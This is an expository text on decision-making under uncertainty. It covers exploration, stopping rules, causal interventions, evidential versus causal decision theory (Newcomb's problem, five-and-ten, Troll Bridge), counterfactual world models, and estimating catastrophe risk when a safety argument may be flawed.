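With probability 1/2, the agent never finds the missing action, however long it searches. The chance that it has found nothing is about 0.545 after 10 attempts and 0.505 after 100. If the known action gives a reward of 20 each time and the missing one gives 100, no method has an expected average reward above 60.

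A search with a constant 0.05 chance of success on each try looks worse at the start, but its chance of failing on every try falls to 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%, after 60 tries and keeps shrinking. The table compares these two searches with two others, constructed for this report to show polynomial and exponential time.

| Chance that attempt *t* succeeds after *t* − 1 failures | Chance of no success in *t* attempts | Attempts needed to cut this to 5% | Attempts needed to cut this to 1% |
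|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(*t* + 1)² | (*t* + 2)/(2(*t* + 1)) | Impossible | Impossible |
| Roughly 1/(*t* ln *t*) for large *t* | 1/(1 + ln(*t* + 1)) | About 178 million | About 10⁴³ |
| 1/(*t* + 1) | 1/(*t* + 1) | 19 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 0.95ᵗ | 59 | 90 |

Halpern and colleagues also give an algorithm, URMAX, that learns to play near-optimally whenever this is possible. In each situation, it explores until the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches a set level. A level of ln 20, or about 3, keeps the chance of missing an action at 5% or less, and reaching it takes 60 attempts if each has a discovery probability of 0.05. The algorithm doesn't require the number of actions as input, but it does require D.

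Polynomial time can still be far too long. If one movement in a million is useful and a robot tests movements at random, D stays at one in a million, and the robot needs about three million attempts for a 95% chance of finding a useful movement. The number of movements also depends on how finely the designer divides up time. Rong and colleagues point out that coarse time steps are enough for steering a car round a smooth curve, but a controlled skid requires turning the wheel at precise moments. Ten basic movements can be combined into 111,110 possible actions of up to five steps, or about 11 billion of up to ten steps.

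Rong and colleagues' humanoid robot learned several ways to walk forwards and backwards, some unlike human walking. When discovering actions would take exponential time, Halpern and colleagues advise designers to have engineers supply the actions.

### When to stop

These results concern average reward over a long run, where any loss from a finite search eventually stops mattering. An agent with a single decision to make has to weigh the loss from searching against what it might gain from that decision.

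Suppose the best option found so far is worth *V*. One more attempt costs *c* and has probability *p* of finding a better option, which would be worth *G* more than *V* on average. If the agent stops now, it gets *V*. If it makes one more attempt and then stops, it can expect *V* + *pG* − *c*. So it should search on while

*p* × *G* > *c*

*G* is the gain over the best known option. If the conservationist found a control worth 87, she would gain only 20, because releasing the moth is already worth 67.

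Suppose that each week of enquiries turns up one new option, and that its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If her best option is worth *V*, the chance that the new one beats it is (100 − *V*)/100 and the average gain if it does is (100 − *V*)/2, so *pG* = (100 − *V*)²/200. When *V* is 67, this is about 5.4. If each week of enquiries loses her 2 points on the same scale, she should continue until she has an option worth at least 80. If it loses her 0.5, she should continue until she has one worth at least 90. This rule provides a way to set the threshold for what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means generating and evaluating options until one passes a threshold. Morris and colleagues suggest that people often choose this way.

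More often, she won't know whether a better option exists. Suppose she thinks there is an even chance that some control worth 20 more than the moth exists, and that if it does, each enquiry has a 0.05 chance of finding it. At the start, *p* is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so *pG* is 0.5, and an enquiry that costs 0.25 is worth making. Each failure makes it less likely that the control exists. After 22 failures, that probability has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.24 and *pG* is just under 0.25, so she should stop. At the outset, planning to search until she finds the control or has failed 22 times is worth about 2.3 more than not searching.

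An agent that looks only one attempt ahead can stop too soon if its chances improve with each attempt. Suppose that exactly one of 20 specialists knows of the better control, and that asking each one costs 1.5. The first enquiry has an expected gain of 1/20 × 20 = 1, which is less than its cost, so under the rule she would not ask. But if she keeps asking until she finds the right specialist, she will make 10.5 enquiries on average, which cost 15.75 for a gain of 20. In such cases she should compare the cost and gain of the whole search.

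The rule is weak because the agent has to estimate *p* and *G* for options it has not seen. Its record so far is a poor guide, because the easiest options to find tend to turn up first. Even a long run of failures may be weak evidence about whether further search will succeed. Suppose a better option exists, and the conservationist thinks it equally likely that her chance of finding it is a constant 0.05 per attempt or declines according to the 1/(*t* + 1)² pattern. Twenty failures in a row have a probability of 0.36 in the constant case and 0.52 in the declining case, so they raise her probability for the declining case only from 50% to 59%. Yet her chance of success in the next 20 attempts is 64% in the constant case and about 2% in the declining case.

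Estimates of *G* can also be wrong, and the more candidates an agent compares, the more likely it is that the top score is partly an error. An agent that can't estimate either number well can at least decide in advance how much searching to do, and do some of it in a different way. On the 1/(*t* + 1)² pattern, the attempt after 20 failures has a 1 in 484 chance of success. If the conservationist instead asks someone with fresh ideas, and that search starts out as promising as hers did, its first attempt has a 1 in 4 chance.

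## Predicting what each action would lead to

To predict what each candidate action would lead to, an agent imagines a world in which it performs the action, and it has to decide what else may differ in that world. Suppose a hospital's records show that patients who received a treatment recovered less often than patients who didn't. A doctor deciding whether to treat her next patient could picture a typical treated patient from the records, or she could picture her own patient, exactly as ill as he is now, receiving the treatment. The typical treated patient may be sicker than he is, so the records can make a good treatment look harmful.

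### Interventions

Let half of the patients be severe cases and half mild. Doctors treat 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The recovery rates are as follows (all of these numbers are invented):

| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Mild | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Treatment raises the recovery rate by 0.1 in both groups. But 80% of the treated patients are severe, against only 20% of the untreated ones, and this affects the overall rates:

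Treated: 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58

Untreated: 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.72

A causal model describes such a situation with structural equations. Each equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes and a disturbance, which stands for everything the model leaves out:

severity = *f*₁(disturbance 1)

treatment = *f*₂(severity, disturbance 2)

recovery = *f*₃(severity, treatment, disturbance 3)

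In these equations, changing severity changes who gets treated, but changing treatment doesn't change severity. An intervention sets a variable from outside and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. To predict what would happen if doctors treated everyone, we replace the second equation with "treatment = yes". The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who did the most to develop this method, writes this intervention as do(treatment = yes).

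The adjustment formula calculates the result of an intervention from ordinary records:

P(recovery | do(treatment = *t*)) = sum over severities *s* of P(recovery | *t*, *s*) × P(*s*)

It weights each group by its share of all patients, whereas the raw rates weight each group by its share of the patients who got treatment *t*. Treating everyone gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70, and treating nobody gives 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60. So the treatment raises recovery by 0.10, although the raw recovery rate was 0.14 lower for treated patients than for untreated ones.

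The formula is correct here only if severity accounts for everything that influences both treatment and recovery. If doctors also tend to treat frail patients, and nobody records frailty, some of the distortion remains. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a paper on how machines can predict the results of actions they didn't take, gives the example of a skipper who feels a current and steers against it. The log records his steering but not the current, so a model that learns from the log will confuse the effects of the two. The records must also include both treated and untreated patients in every group, for the same reason that logs from an autopilot that never turns hard provide no evidence about hard turns.

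Adjusting for too much is also a mistake. If the treatment works by bringing down a fever, and the doctor compares only patients whose temperatures were the same afterwards, she will miss the benefit. She should hold fixed whatever the treatment would not affect, such as how ill the patient was beforehand, and let the treatment's effects vary. If she knows her patient's illness is severe, she can skip the averaging and compare 0.5 with 0.4. All this assumes she has the right equations, but an agent unsure of its causal model has to allow for several possible models.

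### Evidential and causal decision theory

Two schools of decision theory disagree about which probabilities belong in the expected utility formula. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act. Causal decision theory uses the probability that the outcome would result if she performed it:

Evidential value of *A* = sum over outcomes *O* of P(*O* | *A*) × (value of *O*)

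Causal value of *A* = sum over outcomes *O* of P(*O* would result if the agent did *A*) × (value of *O*)

The hospital example seems to clearly favor the causal theory. A doctor who knew only the overall rates, and assumed she decides as her colleagues do, would get 0.58 for treating and 0.72 for not treating on the evidential formula, even though withholding a treatment doesn't make anyone's illness milder. Evidential theorists reply that a real doctor has examined her patient. Once she takes into account how ill he is, her decision is no further evidence about it, and both formulas give 0.5 for treating and 0.4 for not treating. The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a general version of this reply in the 1980s.

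To separate the theories, we need a case where the act is still evidence of something it doesn't cause, even after the agent has considered everything she knows. The standard one is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In Kment's version, from *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, a game show gives you an opaque box and lets you choose whether also to take a transparent box containing $1,000. Yesterday an oracle predicted your choice. If she predicted that you would leave the transparent box, a mechanism put $1,000,000 in the opaque one; otherwise, the opaque box is empty. Whichever you choose, you are 99% confident that she was right, and you can't affect the past.

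The evidential values, in dollars, are:

Take one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

Take both: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

To calculate the causal values, let *p* be your probability that the million is in the box. Your choice can't change what is in the box, so *p* is the same for both options. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*p* + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *p* is.

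Causal theorists point out that the opaque box is already either full or empty, and that either way you get $1,000 more by taking both boxes. If you could look inside, you would take both whatever you saw, so it seems odd to do anything else just because you can't look. Evidential theorists answer that people who take one box get rich. A hundred of them would leave with about $99 million in total, while a hundred people who took both boxes would leave with about $1.1 million. Causal theorists reply that the oracle rewards people for being predictable one-boxers, and that each of them still left $1,000 behind. They can agree that paying to become a one-boxer before the prediction would have been worthwhile.

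The oracle doesn't have to be very accurate for the theories to disagree. With these prizes, the evidential formula favours taking one box as soon as her accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Cases without oracles can have the same structure. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) consider two robots that run the same program and have had the same experiences. Each robot has to decide whether to reason as if it were choosing for both. But the theories agree about the conservationist, because her decision to release the moth isn't evidence about what moths eat.

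In causal decision theory, an agent should predict what the world would be like after each act, including what other people would do, rather than count up what the act causes. Kment shows the difference with a case in which the world will improve if either you or Mary presses a button before midnight. You are certain that Mary will press hers just after eight. If you press yours now, you will cause the improvement, but the world would have improved anyway. If you care only about the improvement, pressing and not pressing are equally good.

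### Closest worlds

To use the causal formula, an agent needs a way to work out what would happen if it took a given action. On the standard account, developed by the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973), "If I did *A*, *O* would result" is true if, among the possible worlds where I do *A*, *O* holds in those most like the actual world.

The prediction then depends on what makes worlds alike. On Lewis's account, as Kment explains it, the closest worlds share our history until the act or just before it. Then a small event, which may break a law of nature, leads to the act, and afterwards the laws hold as usual. An intervention works in much the same way, since it overrides the equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged.

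This account normally rules out backtracking, which means reasoning from an imagined act to a different past. For example, someone is backtracking if they say "if I took one box, the oracle would have predicted it, so the million would be there", and so is a doctor who says "if I treated this patient, he would have been a severe case". Anyone who chooses an act this way is counting effects the act can't have. Backtracking is allowed only in imagined cases of backwards causation, where the act would affect the past.

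An agent should sometimes hold later events fixed too. If you turn down lottery ticket 17 and it then wins a random draw, it seems true that you would have won by buying it, because buying a ticket has no effect on the draw. But 17 might well have lost if the company had used a different machine, since that would have affected the draw.

The best cases against the ban on backtracking come from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In one of them, which Kment discusses, you are certain that the past and the laws of nature settle everything you do. You can raise your arm or keep it down, and each choice is a bet on whether the past and the laws ruled out raising it:

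| | They ruled out raising it | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise your arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

If you raise your arm, the past didn't rule it out and you lose $1; if you keep it down, the past did rule out raising it and you win $1. Keeping it down is plainly better. But the causal formula holds the past fixed. If *p* is the probability that the past ruled out raising your arm, the expected value is 11*p* − 1 dollars for raising it and 11*p* − 10 dollars for keeping it down. The formula therefore gives raising it a value $9 higher, even though you know you will lose $1 if you do.

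Another of Ahmed's cases uses the small break in the laws. You are confident that a certain principle is a law of nature and that, together with the past, it determines everything that happens. You can assert or deny the principle, and you only want to say something true. If you in fact assert it and it is true, Lewis's closest world in which you deny it has the same past but a different action, so the principle is false there and your denial is true. On the causal formula, asserting the principle therefore never scores higher than denying it, however confident you are.

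Causal theorists can reply by changing the measure of closeness so that the laws always hold and the past differs slightly. This gives the right answer in both cases, but Kment constructs a variant of the bet in which it fails. His own theory holds fixed every fact that the decision doesn't causally affect, and evaluates each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with those facts. The agent takes a weighted average of the evidential formula, applied on the assumption that those facts settle what she will do, and the causal formula, applied on the assumption that they don't. The weights depend on how likely she thinks each assumption is. This theory agrees with ordinary causal theory about only some versions of Newcomb's problem, and Kment has to give up the general principle that you should take an option that is better whatever the facts you can't affect.

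Few real decisions involve bets on determinism, so these cases are a poor reason to stop using interventions to predict outcomes in medicine or pest control. But they show that the rule "hold the past fixed" has exceptions, which matter most to an agent whose choices someone else can predict.

### Actions the agent is sure it will not take

Both theories have a problem when an agent knows what it is going to do. The conditional probability of *O* given *A* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *A*. If the agent is certain that it won't do *A*, this is 0/0, so the evidential value of *A* is undefined.

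Even if an agent is only nearly certain that it won't take an action, its estimate of what that action would lead to can be badly wrong. *musings on exploration* points out that a small error in the probabilities grows when the agent divides by a small number. If its probability for "*A* and *O*" is off by 0.001, its estimate of *O* given *A* is off by 0.002 when *A* has probability 0.5, and by 0.5 when *A* has probability 0.002.

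One solution is to say that nobody can predict a choice while making it. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, assumes that a deliberating agent regards every available action as one it might take. He argues that the agent can then read "if I do *A*, *O* will result" as "either I won't do *A*, or *O* will result", without appealing to closest possible worlds. This reading normally causes problems because it makes the sentence true whenever the agent doesn't do *A*. But if the agent believes the sentence and also thinks it might do *A*, it must believe that *O* holds in the cases where it does. An agent may still be sure that it won't jump out of a window tomorrow, which the economist Itzhak Gilboa, whom Bonanno quotes, accommodates by treating tomorrow's choice as a different agent's.

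Bonanno's assumption suits people, who usually can't work out their decisions without making them, but it suits computer programs less well because they may have access to their own code. Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem to show what can go wrong. An agent that wants only money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I get *x*, and if I take the 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10.

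An agent of this kind that searches for long enough always takes the 5, even though its design looks safe. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. It states that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P*. Let *P* be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of *P*. The agent will find it and take the 5.
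2. It then gets 5, so the first half of *P* is true.
3. It doesn't take the 10. In this logic, an "if" sentence about something that doesn't happen is automatically true, so the second half of *P* is true as well.
4. So if there is a proof of *P*, then *P* is true. The agent can prove all of this from its own code.
5. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of *P*. The agent finds it and takes the 5.

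Demski and Garrabrant admit they rigged the example slightly by making 10 the default. An agent that looks for the shortest proofs and chooses a bill based on them will take the 10 here, because the true payoffs are easy to prove. But if the payoffs are harder to work out, the misleading proof can be the shortest one.

They also deny that a little uncertainty solves the problem. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the left path, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects disaster if it goes right, because a damaged agent would do other harmful things too. If it goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

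We could try to avoid these problems with an intervention, where we set "takes the 10" from outside, leave everything else alone and calculate a payoff of $10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that we can do this only because we have already divided the situation into an agent and an environment that responds to it. An agent inside the situation doesn't observe that division and has to build it into its model, which is harder when the environment contains copies of the agent or predictions about it. People take the $10 without difficulty, but it isn't clear how to write down what they are doing.

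### Forced exploration

Agents that learn from experience have a simpler version of the same problem. An agent that wrongly thinks an action is bad will avoid it, so it will never find out that it was wrong. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes this for an agent that gets its probabilities from a kind of betting market. A rich trader can bet that taking the 10 would turn out badly. The market cancels the bet if the agent doesn't take the 10, so the trader never loses money and can keep making the same bet forever.

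The usual remedy is to make the agent occasionally take every action at random. The same agent then learns to take the 10 except when it is exploring. The exploration has to be unpredictable, because if the agent could tell when it was about to explore, it might treat those occasions as special and learn nothing from them about its normal choices.

However, some actions are too dangerous to try. An agent that takes a disastrous action with probability 0.001 at each decision has about a 63% chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 decisions. Choosing what to explore would help. For example, the conservationist could release her moths on one isolated island instead of deciding at random whether to release them everywhere.

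A deeper problem with random exploration is that an action's results can depend on why the agent took it. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer is an excellent judge of character. A random theft might go well, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it and might forgive a single lapse. An applicant with a settled habit of stealing wouldn't get the job. Data from random thefts would therefore make stealing look better than it is. *Two Major Obstacles* describes a similar case, in which an agent gets a large reward for being *predicted* to take the 5. Random exploration doesn't change the prediction, so the agent finds that the 10 always gives slightly more, settles on it, and never gets the large reward.

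Exploration can also make a good action look bad. In *musings on exploration*, a troll blows up a bridge exactly when the agent crosses it as an exploration step. Staying put is worth 0.5, crossing safely is worth 1 and being blown up is worth 0. An agent that learns only from exploratory crossings will see them all score 0 and stay put, even though a deliberate crossing would be safe.

*Troll Bridge* gives a version for agents that reason about themselves, in which crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion −10 and staying put 0. To avoid misleading proofs like the one about the $10, the agent follows a "chicken rule": if it is ever certain that it won't take an action, it takes that action. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion, it would cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would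 then blow up the bridge. Such a proof would therefore make its own conclusion true, and by Löb's theorem the proof exists. The agent stays put, and would do so even if an explosion were only a millionth of a point worse than staying put. A learning agent that explores at random may cross safely for a long time and then stop crossing for good when it finds the proof.

One commenter on *Troll Bridge* thinks the agent's reasoning is sane, since the agent really would have to be inconsistent to cross. The author replies that we can't judge a chess move by assuming only a madman would play it, but concedes that the problem may be too hard. Giving up the chicken rule would bring back the misleading proofs, which are much more common.

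In all of these cases except the dangerous actions, something in the environment responds to the agent's reasons for acting. Moths don't respond to the conservationist's reasons, so the conservationist can trust a trial's results as long as conditions on the island are like those elsewhere. An agent that deals with people, or with other programs that can read its code, has less reason to trust what it learns from random trials.

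### What would have happened in this very event

The agent may also want to know what would have happened if it had acted differently on one particular occasion. It can't learn this from interventions, because they average over everything that might have happened, and the agent has now seen some of what did happen.

Suppose the doctor treats a severe patient and he doesn't recover. We can't determine the probability that he would have recovered without the treatment from the hospital's records, or from a randomised trial of any size, because the data could be the same whether the treatment harms some patients or none. The recovery rate for untreated severe patients is 0.4, but that rate includes patients who would also have recovered with treatment, and he isn't one of them. If the treatment never harms anyone, every patient who would recover without it would also recover with it, so the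 probability is 0. If the treatment cures some patients and harms others, the probability could be as high as 0.8. In that extreme case, the 40% who would recover untreated are all among the 50% who don't recover when treated, and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

*Counterfactual World Models* proves a general version of this. A world model trained only on what actually happened can't determine what would have happened in a particular event, however accurate it is and however much data it has. Determining that also requires an assumption about how chance and the action combine.

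The assumption that *Counterfactual World Models* uses is that the action and the hidden disturbance act as separate forces over a short time. The rule is then:

estimated alternative outcome = observed outcome + (prediction for the alternative action − prediction for the actual action)

In an invented example, a model predicts that a boat will end up 10 metres east on one heading and 4 metres east on another. The boat takes the first heading and ends up 13 metres east, so the current must have pushed it 3 metres further than expected. Adding the same push to the other prediction puts the boat at about 4 + 3 = 7 metres east on that heading. This rule fails if the disturbance scales the action instead of adding to it. If a worn motor turns a command of 10 into a movement of 8, the rule predicts that a command of 20 would have produced 18, but it would have produced 16.

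The researchers tested the rule in simulators, where they could replay the same event with a different action. The four simulators in the main comparison were a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a robot arm and a task of carrying liquid. The models learned from images of 8,000 episodes per simulator and never saw a replay during training. The score is the share of the variation in the true alternative outcomes that each method explained:

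| Method | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| World model without the observed outcome | 38–46% |
| Exact simulator without the observed outcome | 49–51% |
| Assuming that the action made no difference | 7–44% |
| World model corrected with the observed outcome | 86–96% |

The exact simulator had all the information except which disturbance had occurred, so seeing the outcome helped more than having a perfect model. Using outcomes from other events in the correction lowered the score to between −15% and 6%, where a negative score is worse than always guessing the average. An underwater vehicle needed more data, with scores of 71–74% from 8,000 episodes and 90–94% from sixteen times as many. These scores depend on a component that converts image features into physical quantities such as position, which needs training data with those quantities labelled. Without this component, the scores on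 the first four simulators were 73–94%.

The rule failed where the theory predicted it would. When the disturbance scaled the commands to the robot hand, the corrected predictions scored about −12%, against 41–42% for the same model without the correction. The rule also made predictions worse in a task where a pusher might or might not touch a block. Ordinary data can reveal some of these failures in advance, for example if outcomes vary more under some actions than others, but can't show that the rule is safe.

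The researchers also tested whether hindsight improves choices. After one attempt, a planner had to find the action that would have reached a goal in that same event. It succeeded in 35–69% of events with the corrected model, 9–25% with the uncorrected one and 14–23% with the exact simulator. Whether the correction helped future decisions depended on whether the disturbance lasted. When the same fault persisted for a whole episode, using the correction in later steps raised success from 4–25% to 11–51%. When each step had a new disturbance, success changed by between −4 and 6 points. When there was no disturbance, success fell by 4–15 points. So if the conservationist's first release fails because of a drought, she should expect the same next year only if the drought is likely to continue.

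Hindsight can also help an agent learn a general policy, where errors about individual events matter less. *Look Back* (Kim, Abbasov and colleagues, 2026) trains agents by comparing what happened with what a model predicts would have happened, under the same luck, if the agent had acted differently. It proves that any causal model that gives the right probabilities for each action will give the right update on average, even if it is wrong about individual events. A poor choice among such models only makes the updates noisier.

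They tested this on the Chrome browser's dinosaur game, where a running dinosaur must jump over or duck under obstacles that appear at random. An agent trained with an ordinary world model predicts new obstacles each time it considers a different action, while one trained with a counterfactual model keeps the obstacles it actually met. Over 15 training runs, agents trained with the counterfactual model hit 3.8% of obstacles on average, compared with 7.9% for those trained with the ordinary one. The spreads were 1.2 and 14.1 points, which suggests that a few very bad runs with the ordinary model account for much of the gap. Average survival times were 109 and 97.5, with spreads of about 19 and 28, which means that many individual runs must have overlapped.

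## Listing outcomes, including those the model leaves out

The conservationist's world model covers only moths, cacti and the weather, so however carefully she uses it, it can't predict that the moth will eat native plants. She can widen her list of outcomes by using several models and then allowing for the chance that all of them are wrong.

### Averaging over several models

Suppose an ecologist offers her a second model, in which the moth also attacks native plants. Release is worth 67 in her own model and −200 in the ecologist's, and uprooting is worth 20 in both (these numbers, like the others about her in this section, are invented). If she gives her own model a probability of 0.9 and the ecologist's 0.1, then

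EU(release) = 0.9 × 67 + 0.1 × (−200) = 40.3

Release still beats uprooting, and would do so until the probability of the ecologist's model passed about 0.18.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026), a theoretical paper about agents that are unsure which causal model is right, uses the same kind of average. It weights an intervention's expected utility in each model by the agent's probability for that model. In its framework, luck varies from one occasion to the next but the true model stays the same. If the conservationist releases moths in ten regions, good and bad luck will partly cancel out, but if the ecologist is right, native plants are at risk in all ten.

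Because the true model stays the same, she can learn about it from a trial. She multiplies each model's probability by the probability of the trial's result under that model, then rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose damage to native plants on a trial island has probability 0.05 in her model, because of other pests, and 0.6 in the ecologist's. If she finds damage, the products are 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The probability of the ecologist's model rises from 0.1 to 0.57, and the value of release falls to about −86.

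An average of several models' predictions covers only the outcomes that at least one of the models includes, and people with similar training tend to build models that leave out similar outcomes. If none of the models includes a crop disease carried by moths, the average gives that disease a probability of zero.

### When every model may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, address this problem for catastrophes with very low calculated probabilities. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the chance on the assumption that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. X can happen when A is true or when A is false, so

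P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X | A) × P(A), and the same holds for "not A". Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose this is 10⁻⁹, the argument has a 10⁻³ chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻³ if it is flawed. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

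This is about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument was flawed.

The correction matters much less for ordinary probabilities. If there is a one in ten chance that the conservationist's reasoning about the moth is flawed, and an even chance of success if it is, her estimate of 0.7 becomes 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68. Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, doubt about an argument could lower a risk as easily as raise it, but when the calculated risk is 10⁻⁹, practically any other figure would be higher.

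Retraction rates can help estimate the chance that a scientific paper is flawed. Journals in a large biomedical database retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. According to one statistical model, the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws are probably more common than the model's estimate, because journals don't retract every flawed paper.

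Ord and colleagues also split the question into three parts, assuming that errors of calculation are independent of the other two kinds:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

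### Particle colliders and the last number

Before a heavy-ion collider opened at Brookhaven, some people feared it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into the same matter. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. Ord and colleagues point out that the argument took about 30 steps, and that even a 10⁻⁴ chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. If the chance of disaster given an error is one in a thousand, the second term of the formula is 3 × 10⁻⁶, or 1,500 times the published limit.

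In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety case. The case relied on natural collisions between particles in space not having destroyed the Earth or the stars we can see. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be left to observe a destroyed Earth. They corrected for this and still put the risk below 10⁻¹² per year. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, which is why the formula includes P(X | not A) as well as P(not A).

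Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk for the Large Hadron Collider. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If the limit is 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the safety argument is flawed, P(not A), multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, P(X | not A), must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one such argument in 10,000 has a serious flaw, P(X | not A) must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report shouldn't be the final word.

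A physicist who worked on the safety analysis had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) suggests that the chance of a flaw in the analysis is much higher, between one in 100 and one in 10. It concludes that the upper limit on the risk depends mostly on the chance that the analysis is wrong. But the risk would reach that limit only if a flaw in the analysis made disaster certain.

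P(X | not A) is the hardest number to choose, and the answer depends heavily on it. With a 10⁻³ chance of a flaw and a calculated risk of 10⁻⁹:

- if P(X | not A) is 1/2, the risk is 5 × 10⁻⁴
- if it is 10⁻³, the risk is about 10⁻⁶
- if it is 10⁻⁹, the risk stays at 10⁻⁹

The formula doesn't determine which of these an agent should use. The agent has to ask how likely the catastrophe would seem if nobody had produced the argument, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea of this for colliders.

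A second argument that doesn't depend on the first can help. The Geneva safety analysis gave three reasons not to fear black holes. Several physical theories imply that any black holes would decay at once. Black holes that didn't decay would be dangerous only if they could quickly shed their electric charge, which current physics suggests they couldn't. And if they could, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If two independent arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But if both rely on the same assumption, and it has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both fail is at least one in 10,000.

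The formula also applies to the paper that proposes it. If there is a 90% chance that the paper is wrong and we should take safety reports at face value, the risk in the first example is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about 10⁻⁷, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### Reasoning about a catch-all

"Not A" is a catch-all, because it covers every way the argument could fail without naming any of them. Many philosophers doubt that an agent can reason properly with a catch-all. To update on evidence, the agent needs a likelihood for each possibility, which is the probability of the evidence if that possibility is true.

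Suppose the conservationist's moths die out on the trial island. She gives cold weather a probability of 0.5, predatory ants 0.4 and "something else" 0.1. She then finds white spots on the dead moths, which would have a probability of only 0.02 if cold or ants had killed them. The likelihood of white spots given "something else" depends on what else killed the moths, since a fungus might well cause them and a pesticide probably wouldn't. If she sets that likelihood at 0.5, the probability of "something else" rises to 0.74. If she sets it at 0.02, the probability stays at 0.1. The probabilities of cold and ants remain in the ratio 5 to 4 either way.

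Some philosophers therefore give the catch-all no probability and compare only the listed hypotheses. Wesley Salmon, who took this view, wrote of the "utter intractability" of the catch-all's probability. Comparing the listed hypotheses may be enough for choosing between two scientific theories, but calculating expected utility requires a probability for everything that could affect the result.

de Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the catch-all as part of orthodox Bayesianism. On this view, a rational agent's degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and she updates them on evidence in the standard way. Her possibilities must also cover everything that could be true, so if her list is incomplete, she needs an entry for the rest.

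de Canson argues that we can know a lot about a catch-all without knowing what is in it. Suppose someone gives you a wrapped book, and the only kinds of book you can think of are novels and poetry. If the giver loves experimental literature, you have good reason to think it is something else. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many past theories failed has reason to expect that the true one is not yet on the list. Listed possibilities can be just as obscure, because someone with no training in physics may not understand any of the theories on offer. For de Canson, becoming aware of short stories means splitting "something else" into "short stories" and "something else again". Splitting poems into verse and prose poems works in the same way.

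Steele and Stefánsson don't accept this as a general model. They doubt that anyone can grasp *all* the other ways the world might be, and many people don't suspect that they have missed anything. They prefer to let the space of possibilities grow. But they allow a narrower catch-all for an agent who suspects an omission, so a decision maker in that position can include one on either view. The book example shows how she might find a probability for it. The example helps less with the white spots, because the conservationist has no record of how often unknown causes leave them.

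### How much people leave out

People tend to give catch-all categories too little probability. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six specific branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, other engine problems and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

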